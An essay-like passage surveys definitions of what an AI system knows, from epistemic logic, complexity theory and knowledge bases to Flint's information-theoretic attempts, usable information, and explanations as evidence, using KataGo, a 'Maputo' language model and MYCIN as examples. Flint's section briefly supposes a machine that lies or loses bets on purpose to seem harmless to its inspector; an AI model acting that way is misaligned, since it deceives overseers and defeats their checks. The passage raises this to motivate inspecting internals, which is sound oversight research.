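Halpern and colleagues apply the distinction between implicit and algorithmic knowledge to encrypted messages. Two people receive the same message, but only one has the key. Both have implicit knowledge of the content, but only the person with the key has algorithmic knowledge of it, because the other has too little computing power to extract the content from the message. In blackjack, an expert who counts cards has better data than a novice and a better algorithm for using it.

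This repair leaves hardly any general laws of knowledge. An algorithm can output "Yes" to a falsehood, in which case X describes belief. To ensure that whatever is known is true, Halpern and colleagues require the algorithm to be sound, meaning that it outputs "Yes" only when Kp holds and "No" only when it doesn't. An algorithm that always outputs "?" is also sound, so soundness alone doesn't show expertise. Testing for soundness still requires Hintikka's idealised notion of knowledge, K.

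We could apply this definition to KataGo by counting it as answering "Yes" to "Black can force a win from here" whenever it estimates Black's chance of winning at above 99 per cent. It would then have algorithmic knowledge about many positions and presumably none about the empty board, which seems right. But the 99 per cent threshold is our choice, and KataGo's answer may change if its search runs for longer. The cyclic attack also suggests that the rule would be unsound, since KataGo misjudges large rings of stones.

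It is also unclear which parts of KataGo are its algorithm and which are its data. Halpern and colleagues treat the algorithm as the agent's know-how and the data as its factual knowledge, but they admit that the division can be arbitrary. For example, a cryptographic key could be either data or part of the decryption procedure. A neural network's weights are also hard to classify, because they serve as both.

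### Aaronson on answering efficiently

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that the time needed to find an answer is part of what we mean by knowledge. His example in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) is the largest known prime number at the time, 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Its digits would fill about 30,000 pages, but mathematicians would call it known even if nobody could print them. A number needs more to be a known prime than an expression that picks it out uniquely and a proof that it is prime. Otherwise, anyone could break the record with "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1". This expression also picks out exactly one number, which is certainly prime, but nobody would call that number a known prime, even though a simple program is guaranteed to find it eventually.

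Aaronson's explanation is that a fast method exists for writing out the digits of 2ᵏ − 1, with the number of steps growing in proportion to the number of digits. Nobody had a comparably fast method that provably finds the next prime. "Fast" here means that the number of steps for a problem of size n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n², rather than exponentially, like 2ⁿ.

Aaronson applies the same idea to an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. You can probably confirm quickly that 43 × 37 = 1591, since the product equals 40² − 3². You probably can't find the prime factors of 1591 as easily, although the answer is the same fact. For Aaronson, each question belongs to an infinite family of questions, and knowing the answer means having a fast method for the whole family. A person can have a fast method for multiplying but none for factoring. The Maputo model could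 be in a similar position if it can go from countries to capitals but not from capitals to countries.

This also avoids assuming omniscience. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed a few simple operations that anyone should count as fast, such as addition and multiplication, along with rules for combining them. The functions that can be built from these are exactly those that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, the technical sense of "fast" above. So we can assume that an agent combines its methods perfectly without assuming that it can calculate everything.

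One of the three objections Aaronson discusses is that the problem has only moved, because an agent may have a suitable method without realising what it is for, and a full theory would have to explain that too. Another is that every question belongs to many families of questions. People generally find it hard to decide whether a large number is a product of smaller ones, but anyone can see that 432,150 is, because it ends in 0. This objection resembles the generality problem for reliabilism. Aaronson answers that a person must have a fast method for some family and recognise that the question belongs to it.

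The last objection applies to both ordinary chess and Go on a 19-by-19 board. Perfect play at chess might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, which is hopeless in practice, but that number is fixed, and a theory about growth rates cannot classify a fixed number as slow. Aaronson replies that growth rates have usually been a good guide to what is feasible. That is reasonable, but it means that the theory alone does not explain why nobody knows who wins at Go with perfect play. He accepts that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, and he doesn't know whether a satisfying account is possible.

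### Telling, asking and listing

A different tradition began with engineers who wanted to build programs that know things. Such a program uses a **knowledge base**, a store of facts kept separate from the rest of its code. In *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984), Hector Levesque proposed characterising a knowledge base by what someone can tell it and ask it, rather than by its internal structure.

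Suppose we tell a knowledge base that Maputo is the capital of Mozambique, that all capitals are cities and that Malawi has a capital. If we ask whether Maputo is a city, it should answer yes, although we never told it that. Levesque also allowed questions about the knowledge base's own knowledge. If we ask whether it knows which city is Malawi's capital, it should answer no, even though it knows that Malawi has one.

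Requiring a knowledge base to answer "Yes" to everything that follows from what it has been told amounts to requiring omniscience, and for many kinds of sentence no program could meet this requirement in a reasonable time. Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) therefore offered a weaker logic for what an agent actually believes. Halpern and colleagues describe how a knowledge base could use it. For sentences in a certain standard form, the program can quickly check whether an answer follows in the weaker logic, then output "Yes" if it does and "?" if it doesn't. Every "Yes" is correct, but the program misses some consequences. Researchers are still working on this compromise, and the second edition of Levesque and Lakemeyer's *The Logic of Knowledge Bases* (2022) includes new results on reasoning that a computer can finish in practice.

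Alexander, in *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further and leaves the word "know" to the machine. He imagines a machine that understands ordinary English and obeys commands. It knows a sentence of arithmetic if it would eventually include that sentence in its response to the command "Enumerate all the EA-sentences which you know." (EA, or epistemic arithmetic, is the language of ordinary arithmetic with Hintikka's K added.)

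The definition isn't circular, though it may look it, because the machine's response depends on how the machine understands "know", not on what Alexander means by it. He compares it to defining "blurple" as the colour of the card Alice picks, red or blue, when Bob demands the blurple one. Alice has never heard of the definition, so it can't influence her choice. The advantage of Alexander's definition is that it covers machines that work quite differently inside. If scientists found that one machine kept its knowledge in "Memory Bank 35", a definition based on that discovery wouldn't apply to a machine with no such memory bank.

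Alexander proves that if a machine must answer yes or no when asked whether it knows each sentence of arithmetic, and never says yes to a falsehood, it must either deny knowing one of the standard axioms or say yes to p and to "p implies q" but no to q. This is because no mechanical procedure can sort every sentence of arithmetic into those that follow from the axioms and those that don't. Such a procedure could also work out whether any given computer program will ever stop, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. A machine that lists what it knows avoids this problem, because a sentence that has not appeared yet may still appear later. But for the same reason, an inspector who reads the list as it grows can never be sure that the machine doesn't know something.

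The machine is also highly idealised, since it lists sentences forever and never runs out of memory. Alexander expects it to know the axioms of arithmetic and to take simple logical steps. A machine that does both without limit will eventually list everything that follows from the axioms, so his account again assumes unlimited reasoning. His definition also doesn't require the listed sentences to be true. He treats truth as a property that some machines have and others lack, so some of what he calls knowledge could be false.

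Aaronson, Levesque and Alexander all define knowledge by how a system responds to requests, whether it has to answer quickly, reply to a query or produce a list. None of their definitions requires an explanation. The Maputo model could satisfy any of the three and still be unable to explain at all how it arrived at "Maputo".

### Systems built from sentences

These theories work best for programs built out of sentences. Haas imagines a robot that believes snow is white because its memory contains the expression "(white snow)". Its memory holds only finitely many sentences at any time, so the robot is not omniscient. An engineer can list the robot's beliefs by reading its memory, though Aaronson objects that a bare list of known sentences does not explain how or why anyone knows them.

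Lecture slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005) compare two short programs that print the colours of things. Both print that snow is white, grass is green and the sky is yellow. The first has a separate instruction for each answer. The second stores facts, including that grass is made of vegetation and that vegetation is green, and works out the colour of grass from them. One could describe either program as believing that grass is green, but only the second has a knowledge base. Changing its fact about vegetation would also change its answer about grass, and it can give the colour of vegetation, which the first program cannot.

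A trained network may resemble either program, and its answers about snow, grass and sky would not show which. Nobody wrote sentences into its weights, so there is no list of them to read. Accepting sentences as input does not make a language model a knowledge base. We can "tell" it something in a prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged, or by further training, which may also change its answers to unrelated questions. KataGo does not accept sentences at all, so someone has to decide which statements about Go its numbers correspond to.

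Epistemic logic assumes that decision has already been made. Hintikka's definition starts from a given set of situations that an agent's information leaves open, and the algorithm of Halpern and colleagues takes a sentence as input. A logician can work out what follows from "this group of stones is dead", but the logic provides no method for finding which of KataGo's activations, if any, mean that.

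## Knowledge as information in a physical system

Another approach looks for knowledge in the physical state of a machine, without deciding beforehand what any part of that state means. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Flint (2021) imagined a sealed shipping container with plants, animals and computers inside, and someone who points to a region of it and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asked what this claim would mean at the level of physics and how anyone could test it.

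Flint asked because he would want to know if his robot vacuum cleaner had developed a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, so that he could switch it off. He did not want to rely on questioning it, because a machine could lie, or even lose bets on purpose, to seem harmless. The definition therefore had to apply to the machine's internals. It also could not assume that the region contained agents or computers, since an inspector might not know whether it did. Flint did not require the definition to be practical to use. He tried four definitions and rejected all of them.

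### Resemblance and mutual information

Flint's first definition was that knowledge accumulates in a region when the region comes to look more like its surroundings, as a map looks like the territory. This fits a sailing ship charting a coast on paper, where the lines match the shoreline better each day. But it fails if the same chart is a computer file, which is a pattern of electric charges that looks nothing like a coast. It also fails for a language model, whose weights can hold information about Mozambique without looking like it.

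His second definition used **mutual information**, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another, whatever form the record takes. It depends on entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the state of something. If X has possible states x with probabilities p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the mutual information between X and Y is

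I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two taken together. If X and Y are unrelated, H(X, Y) equals H(X) + H(Y) and the mutual information is zero.

In one of Flint's examples, a computer with a camera searches the container for an object and stores its location. Suppose that the object is equally likely to be in any of four places. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, so the entropy of its location is 2 bits. After the search, the computer's memory reads 00, 01, 10 or 11 depending on the place, so the memory also has an entropy of 2 bits. Each place goes with exactly one reading, which leaves only four combinations, so the entropy of the pair is 2 bits as well:

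I(location; memory) = 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits

To calculate this, an inspector would have to run the search many times with the object in different places, because one look inside the container would not show which readings go with which places.

The trouble is that light from the object also falls on the computer's casing, where it disturbs electrons and chemical bonds. Suppose that each of the four places leaves a different pattern on the casing. Suppose also that the casing has eight equally likely arrangements of dust, which have nothing to do with the object. The casing then has 32 possible states and an entropy of 5 bits. Its state determines the object's location, so the pair also has 32 states:

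I(location; casing) = 2 + 5 − 5 = 2 bits

The casing has as much information about the object as the memory does, but nobody would say the casing knows where the object is. Similarly, a rock orbiting the Earth gathers a huge amount of information about human affairs from the light that reaches it.

One reader objected that other influences on the casing would blur these patterns. If noise replaced the true pattern half the time with one of the four chosen at random, the mutual information would fall to about 0.45 bits. But a casing can hold many imprints, and if the noise affected each one separately, together they would still identify the location almost perfectly. Noise therefore weakens Flint's counterexample but does not remove it.

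Mutual information also works badly for facts that could not have been different. The rules of Go determine who wins from a given position under perfect play, so the answer has zero entropy and nothing can carry information about it. If we choose positions at random instead, the winner varies, but the board already contains all the information about who wins, so KataGo cannot add any. This is the problem of logical omniscience again, because mutual information does not depend on how long it would take to work out the winner.

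### Digital layers and the data recorder

*Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, Flint's third attempt, excludes the casing by counting only information in digital form. A **digital abstraction layer** is a way of grouping a system's detailed physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but a computer treats each arrangement as either "high" or "low". Someone who knows which cells are high can predict what the computer will do next without knowing where any electron is. DNA has a similar layer, in which each of the four letters covers many arrangements of atoms.

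Under this definition, a region's knowledge is the mutual information between the groups in its digital layer and the detailed physical state of the whole system. The faint marks on the casing don't form a digital layer, so they don't count as knowledge.

Flint's counterexample was a computer that records everything its camera sees. It has at least as much information about its surroundings as a computer that uses the same images to build a model of them. Building the model involves no new observations, so it cannot add information. This is a general result, called the data processing inequality. For any function t,

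I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

A computer that replaced its recordings with a model would usually lose information, and therefore knowledge by Flint's definition. But Flint would worry much more about a vacuum cleaner with a model of human psychology than about one with a disk full of video.

A reader found a further problem. Flint had hoped that digital layers would account for self-knowledge, as when a computer uses an electron microscope to map its own processor. But the detailed physical state of a computer determines which group it is in, so the entropy of the two together is just the entropy of the detailed state:

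I(group; detailed state) = H(group) + H(detailed state) − H(detailed state) = H(group)

Flint agreed that he had overlooked this. The problem goes beyond self-knowledge. His definition compares the region with the whole system, which includes the region, so the result is always the entropy of the region's own digital states. A computer that filled its memory with random digits would score at least as well as one that filled it with charts.

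### Dretske on information and belief

Fred Dretske, who wanted a definition that allowed frogs to know things, had based a theory of knowledge on information in a 1981 book. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, but P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows. In other words, the signal makes certain something that was uncertain before. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty.

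Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused by information. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times more. You know your friend has arrived if that pattern makes you believe it, but not if any knock would have convinced you. The theory also explains why Smith, the job applicant in Gettier's example, lacked knowledge. His conclusion rested on the false belief that Jones would get the job. No signal can carry false information, so Smith never had the information that Jones would get it.

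Dretske held that information exists in things whether or not anyone can extract it, so he would have accepted that a computer's casing contains information. He also explained that to recognise an apple, a system has to discard the details of the apple's size, colour and surroundings and keep only the fact that it is an apple. A data recorder does not do this, and a computer that merely passed on everything it received would not recognise anything. Recognition therefore requires the loss of information that was a problem for Flint's definition.

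A common objection is that real signals almost never make anything certain. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary published with Dretske's summary, points out that Geiger counters miss some particles and sometimes click when there are none. It would be absurd to conclude that they provide no information. Dretske required certainty partly because he thought information should survive copying. If each of two steps in a chain is only 91 per cent reliable, the whole chain may be only about 83 per cent reliable. With a threshold of 90 per cent, each step would transmit information but the whole chain would not. Suppes replied that information does decay as people pass it on, and that a theory should allow for this.

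Dretske answered doubts about certainty by saying that we treat some conditions as fixed, such as the spring in a gauge not breaking. He admitted that the choice of conditions is partly arbitrary. The Maputo model's answer carries the information that Maputo is the capital if we take it as fixed that the training text was accurate and that the model recalls capitals correctly, but not if we allow for mistakes in either. The theory also covers only the perception of facts that could have been otherwise, which excludes most of what KataGo might know about Go. It would not have met Flint's requirements either, because an inspector would first have to find the beliefs.

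### Sensitivity of action

Flint's last attempt, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, replaces belief with action. Suppose a computer is trying to locate a satellite and has only enough power to send it one message. At first the computer has a fair chance of success wherever the satellite is. As it gathers observations, it settles on one position, and it will then fail if the satellite is anywhere else. Flint proposed that a system has knowledge to the extent that its success depends on the world being a particular way. He noted that this is odd, since we usually think knowledge makes people more flexible.

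Flint turned the idea into a test using a computer-driven go-kart that plans each turn with a camera. Just as the go-kart enters a right turn, we freeze the world and replace the turn with a left one. The go-kart will handle the left turn worse than if it had approached it normally, which shows that it had accumulated some knowledge of the right turn. A simpler go-kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects itself. It does equally badly whether or not we switch the turns, so it had no such knowledge. Fitting it with a data recorder would not change the result, as Flint intended.

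The Maputo model would pass a version of this test. In a world where Beira had always been the capital of Mozambique, it would answer questions about the country worse than a model trained in that world.

Flint rejected this definition because it fails for a ship that maps a coastline accurately and then sinks before anyone can use the map. No action ever depends on the map, so by this definition there was no knowledge on the ship, although anyone who went aboard could have seen that there was. A neural network might also work out something that never affects its behavior, and Flint particularly wanted to be able to detect that.

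A reader pointed out that Flint had counted the map as knowledge but not the data recorder, even though we could also take the recorder out of the go-kart and find accurate recordings on it. The reader suggested that the difference was how much computation it takes to use them. A map shows the shape of the coast directly, whereas someone would have to reconstruct the track from the recorder's data.

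### The effort of extraction

Some readers thought Flint had given up on mutual information too soon. A commenter on Flint's *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021) argued that mutual information was basically the right definition of knowledge about the world, and that the orbiting rock really has the knowledge Flint's definition implies. With enough time, someone who could examine every particle of the rock could learn about human affairs from it, while someone who could examine it only as an ordinary lump of stone would learn roughly what it was made of and where its largest cracks were. On this view, how much knowledge an object has depends on the level of detail at which we describe it.

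Another reader suggested treating mutual information as the simplest kind of knowledge and building up from there. For example, we could call information accessible if it helps a system achieve a goal, although we would then need to define a goal.

Flint accepted that the rock contains the information but said he was interested in what an AI system could act on. I think his position is better for his purposes, because if we called everything in the rock knowledge, we would just need another word for what the vacuum cleaner might have.

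The most promising reply was that the definition should include the effort of extracting knowledge. A reader proposed counting how many yes-or-no questions someone with no previous experience of a subject could answer by examining a region with limited effort. An ordinary rock would then contain little knowledge, because getting anything out of it is so hard.

Flint liked the limit on effort and illustrated it with four ways of learning chemistry:

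1. a chemistry textbook
2. the journal papers from which someone could work out what is in the textbook
3. the raw data from which someone could work out what is in the papers
4. the apparatus and materials with which someone could produce the data

Each source can answer more questions than the one before it, but the answers take more work. The apparatus is the best source for someone with unlimited time, but the textbook is best for someone who has an afternoon to find out how to make a particular molecule. Most of the textbook's value comes from work its authors have already done. Mutual information doesn't measure that work, and Flint still had no definition of effort.

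### Usable information

A year before Flint's posts, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presented a measure that could fill part of this gap. Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues instead specify a set V of prediction methods that the observer can use. Each method f takes an observation x and assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y, the thing the observer wants to predict. It can also predict without an observation, written as ∅. A method's penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct value, so a confident wrong prediction gets a large penalty.

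The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve, with or without the observation:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

Here "inf" means the lowest value that the methods can reach or approach, and E means the average. The **usable information** that X provides about Y is the reduction in uncertainty:

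I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues also require that the observer can always ignore an observation, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose an army sends long encrypted messages, half of which order an attack and half a retreat. Without seeing a message, the best an enemy can do is give each order a probability of one half, for an average penalty of 1 bit. If none of the enemy's methods can break the code, seeing the encrypted message doesn't help, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Once someone has decrypted the message, the enemy can predict the order with certainty, so the penalty falls to zero and the usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information between the message and the order is 1 bit in both cases, because the encrypted message already determines the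 order. An enemy who could identify the order correctly 90 per cent of the time, and was 90 per cent confident each time, would have about 0.53 bits of usable information.

Decryption can increase usable information because V is limited. Someone who predicts something from a decrypted message could in principle predict it from the encrypted one by decrypting it first. If V contains every method, it includes this combined method, so decrypting the message beforehand gains nothing. Decrypting it beforehand can help when V contains ordinary reading but not codebreaking. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable, so the data processing inequality still holds for mutual information.

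This gives better answers in several of the earlier cases. For an observer who cannot analyse hours of video, a model derived from the video can provide more usable information than the recording. The map on the sinking ship counts because someone could use it, even if nobody does. KataGo can also add usable information to a Go position, because an amateur who sees its estimate of each side's chances can usually predict the winner better than one who sees only the board.

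Unlike mutual information, which is symmetric, usable information also depends on direction. Modern cryptography assumes that some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For an observer with realistic computing power, the input of such a calculation provides much more usable information about the output than the output does about the input.

### The choice of observer and questions

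The drawback of these improvements is that an object no longer has a fixed amount of information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative", and an experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how much the observer can matter. Some methods for making automated decisions fairer try to remove information about characteristics such as race or gender by altering the data until a particular kind of neural network can no longer predict them. On three standard datasets, this worked well against the kind of network used in training, but other kinds could usually recover more of the information. A test with only the first kind would have suggested that the information was gone.

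In another experiment by Xu and colleagues, the observer's limits made the measure more informative. They generated videos of two moving digits whose motion followed fixed rules, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information. A neural network was better at predicting a frame from one close to it in time than from a more distant one. With that network as the observer, usable information was enough to put frames in the right order if they were fewer than nine frames apart.

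The same issue arises inside neural networks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a network's internal representation can contain a lot of information about something but encode it in such a complicated form that little of it is usable. A researcher who trains a small classifier to read facts from activations has therefore chosen that classifier as the observer, and a more powerful one might find more facts.

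The result also depends on which questions we ask, because someone has to choose Y in the formula. Flint noted that laboratory apparatus can easily answer questions such as how far apart two objects are, but a chemist is more likely to want to know which reactions will produce a certain molecule. If we asked what a thermometer read at noon on the third day of an experiment, the raw data would be a better source than the textbook. Counting how many questions a source can answer doesn't avoid the problem, because we could ask whether an apple weighs less than 10 kilograms, less than 10.1 kilograms, and so on forever.

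Flint was reluctant to accept that knowledge depends on who is looking. He imagined an alien object containing instructions for building spaceships, starting with pictures so that any intelligent species could learn to read them. He compared it with a recorder that had crossed space and collected enough data for a sufficiently intelligent mind to work out how to build spaceships. He thought there was surely an objective difference between the two. We could answer that a much wider range of observers can use the alien object, which is a fact about the object rather than about any one reader. But someone would still have to decide which observers to include and how much each should count.

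One reader suggested ranking objects by the length of the shortest program that could decode them, and by points for the importance of the program's output. The program would replace the observer, but someone would still have to decide how many points the output deserves.

To measure what KataGo knows about Go, we could take amateur players as the observers and ask them who will win from each of many positions. We would need the right answers to score their predictions, but for most positions nobody knows who wins under perfect play, so we would have to use the results of actual games. The measurement would also miss any pattern that KataGo relies on but nobody thought to ask about.

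## Why researchers ask for explanations

Researchers don't have to wait for a definition of knowledge. They can ask why a model does what it does and check whether the answers are right. The argument for using explanations as a proxy has four premises:

1. No available definition lets anyone list what a model knows.
2. A system that knows something can often use it to answer questions, and an explanation draws on more of that knowledge than a single answer does.
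3. A correct explanation that also covers new cases is unlikely to be luck.
4. People can often judge an explanation without first defining knowledge.

### Definitions for single facts

Some researchers do define knowledge in a way that a computer can measure. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, say that the field has no well-defined notion of knowledge for language models, and then propose one. They collect correct and incorrect answers to a question, use the model to score each answer, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge is

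K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

Suppose the correct answers to the question about Mozambique's capital are "Maputo" and "the city of Maputo", and the incorrect ones are "Beira", "Nampula" and "Harare". Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives six pairs. If "Beira" scores higher than "the city of Maputo" but the correct answer scores higher in the other five pairs, K is 5/6, or about 0.83. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question. *KScope* (2025) replaces the number with five categories, ranging from consistently correct to consistently wrong. The middle category, absent knowledge, is for a model that favours no answer over the others.

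Both definitions start from a question with a known answer, so neither produces a list of what a model knows. The amount of knowledge measured also depends on the scoring method. Gekhman and colleagues compared scores based on the probabilities in a model's output with scores from a small classifier that reads its activations. The classifier scores indicated more knowledge in all three language models they tested, by 40 per cent on average, but the gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama.

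A researcher who asks for an explanation also has to think of a question. But unlike a score that compares "Maputo" with "Beira", the answer to a why question can include something the researcher had not thought of, such as a weak group of stones on the far side of a Go board.

### Explanations and single answers

The 2024 survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* counts a model as having a piece of knowledge if it answers the matching question correctly. But a model can name the capital of Mozambique using only a link between "Mozambique" and "Maputo". An explanation usually requires more than one such link. For example, the explanation that a Go move stops White from connecting two weak groups contains three claims: both groups are weak, White could have connected them, and the move prevents it. Another player can check all three by playing out the moves.

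A system can know something and be unable to say it. Gekhman and colleagues asked the three models roughly 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9 per cent of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, yet the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one. A poor explanation is therefore weak evidence of ignorance. Researchers can also get the explanation from another source, such as a person who studies the model's activations, as they have to do with KataGo.

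### Luck and new cases

Anyone can guess the winner of a Go game correctly half the time. Suppose a researcher explains how KataGo evaluates a certain kind of position, then uses the explanation to correctly predict its evaluation of ten new positions, where either of two evaluations was equally likely. Ten independent guesses would all be correct with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000.

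An explanation can also expose the kind of luck in Gettier's example. In the earlier case of the faulty atlas, two misprints cancel out and lead a model to answer "Maputo" when asked for the capital of the country that contains Beira. The answer looks right, but an explanation that placed Beira in Eswatini would reveal the mistake.

One objection is that a model may have memorised the explanation too. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models could define concepts almost perfectly but struggled to apply them. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then failed to apply its own explanation. The argument therefore requires explanations that cover new cases.

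The choice of test cases also matters. Before researchers found the cyclic attack, the claim that KataGo recognises when a surrounded group is in danger would have passed many tests on ordinary positions. Testing ten similar positions is closer to running one test than ten. I think this lack of variety is a more serious problem than memorisation, because the tester may not know which differences between positions matter.

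### Judging an explanation

A history teacher can mark an essay on why a war began without a theory of knowledge, and a Go professional can judge an explanation of a move without one too. But they may be judging the wrong quality of the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three qualities. Plausibility is how coherent and understandable people find an explanation, utility is whether it helps them achieve their goal, and faithfulness is how closely it reflects the computation behind the model's output. Sun warns that a readable and persuasive explanation can still misdescribe how the model reached its decision. For example, a professional may confirm that KataGo's move is good for the reason given without learning whether KataGo chose it for that reason.

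Judges can test an explanation without defining knowledge. If the explanation is that KataGo played a move because White's corner is weak, they can strengthen the corner and see whether KataGo still plays the move. They would need to try several such changes, because an extra stone in the corner may also affect the rest of the board. In positions that KataGo evaluates better than any person can, a judge may be unable to tell whether what an explanation says about Go is correct.

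### Plato and Aristotle on knowing why

The idea that people who know something can explain it is at least as old as Plato. In the *Phaedo* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates asks whether a man who knows something can give an account of it, and Simmias says he certainly can. But Simmias fears that after Socrates' death nobody will be able to give a proper account of absolute beauty or goodness, and he agrees that not everyone knows these things. Simmias thus treats the inability to explain something as proof of not knowing it, which is a stronger claim than the argument for using explanations as a proxy for knowledge needs.

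In W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation of the *Meno*, Socrates says that true opinion guides action as well as knowledge does, but tends to run away until someone ties it down with "causal reasoning". The Greek word translated as "causal" is *aitia*, which covers more than causes. *Plato's Epistemology* (2020) questions whether reasoning about the *aitia* is the same as justification.

In the *Theaetetus*, Plato examines the definition of knowledge as true judgement with an account, and rejects every meaning of "account" he considers. One of these is a list of a thing's parts. Someone who knows nothing about syllables might still write the letters of "Theaetetus" in the right order, but Plato denies that this person knows the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* suggests that the person does not understand why those letters are the right ones,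 and that Plato himself thought knowledge required an account of why a true belief is true. By that standard, a list of KataGo's weights is not an account of how it plays.

In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle contrasted experience with art, by which he meant skill guided by an understanding of causes. A person with experience knows that a remedy helped Callias and Socrates when they had a certain disease, while a person with the art knows that it helps everyone with a certain constitution, and why. Aristotle thought that the ability to teach was a sign of knowledge. He said that manual workers who do not know the causes of what they do are like fire, which burns without knowing that it burns. Yet he admitted that people with only experience often succeed more than people with only theory, so he would not have concluded from KataGo's victories that it knows why its moves work.

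*How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) applies a related distinction from Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics* to AI. We can correctly infer that the planets are near from the fact that they do not twinkle. But their nearness is the reason they do not twinkle, so only an argument that starts from their nearness explains anything. Eelink and colleagues argue that a system needs knowledge of causes, as in the second argument, to predict what will happen when someone intervenes. For example, a slippery road may be good evidence of a wet one, but making a road slippery with oil will not make it wet. If they are right, asking what would happen after a change is a good way to test whether an explanation has cause and effect the right way round.

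### Programs that answered WHY and HOW

In the 1970s engineers built programs that could answer questions about their own reasoning. One was MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University developed to advise doctors on infections. It was an **expert system**, a program that reasons with rules collected from human experts. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a RULE command displayed the rule MYCIN was considering, written in the programming language LISP, and the team realised that an English version would be useful to doctors. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added a HOW command.

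In an example from *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, and prints Rule 037. It has already established three of the rule's conditions, including that the organism is rod-shaped. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence, rated 0.8, that the organism belongs to the bacterial family Enterobacteriaceae.

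If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN prints that it needs the category to identify the organism, along with the rule it would use to do so. If the doctor types HOW to ask how MYCIN established an earlier fact, it names the rule it used, or prints "You said so" with the number of the question the doctor answered.

MYCIN could do this because it kept a tree of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried. WHY moved up the tree towards the main goal, and HOW moved down. The developers had also written every rule from 60 basic components, each with a template for translating it into English. MYCIN printed the same rule it used in its reasoning, so its explanations were faithful by design.

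Even so, MYCIN could explain only what its rules contained. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. The drug collects in developing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth, but the rule doesn't mention this, so a user could not learn it by typing WHY. MYCIN also could not give a medical reason for considering bacterial meningitis before viral meningitis, because it tried the rules in the order the developers had entered them.

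Clancey found that the doctors had similar trouble and very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that he had once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but had since decided that a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

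### From stored rules to learned weights

A trained network has no written rules like MYCIN's Rule 037 to print as an explanation. Researchers can record every activation while KataGo chooses a move, which gives them a more detailed record than MYCIN's tree. But the activations have no names, whereas MYCIN's developers had named everything in the tree, such as the shape of an organism, before the program ran. A single weight may also affect KataGo's play in almost every position, so it cannot be the reason for one move the way a rule was the reason for one of MYCIN's questions.

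A neural network also has no stored rule that can be printed as an explanation. A language model can produce a sentence about how it arrived at "Maputo", but it produces that sentence in the same way as any other text, and nothing in its design guarantees that the sentence describes the earlier computation. People who ask for explanations of networks therefore have to check them, whereas MYCIN's users could assume that the printed rule was the one MYCIN had used.

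### The replies to the Go challenge

Nisan, a commenter on Filan's challenge, proposed something like a WHY command for Go programs. Nisan did not believe that a person could know everything a good program knows all at once, but liked the challenge if "know" was meant in a "lazy" sense. A contestant would then need a question-answering system that correctly explains any game, move, position or principle as the program understands it, and could ask for each piece of knowledge when they needed it.

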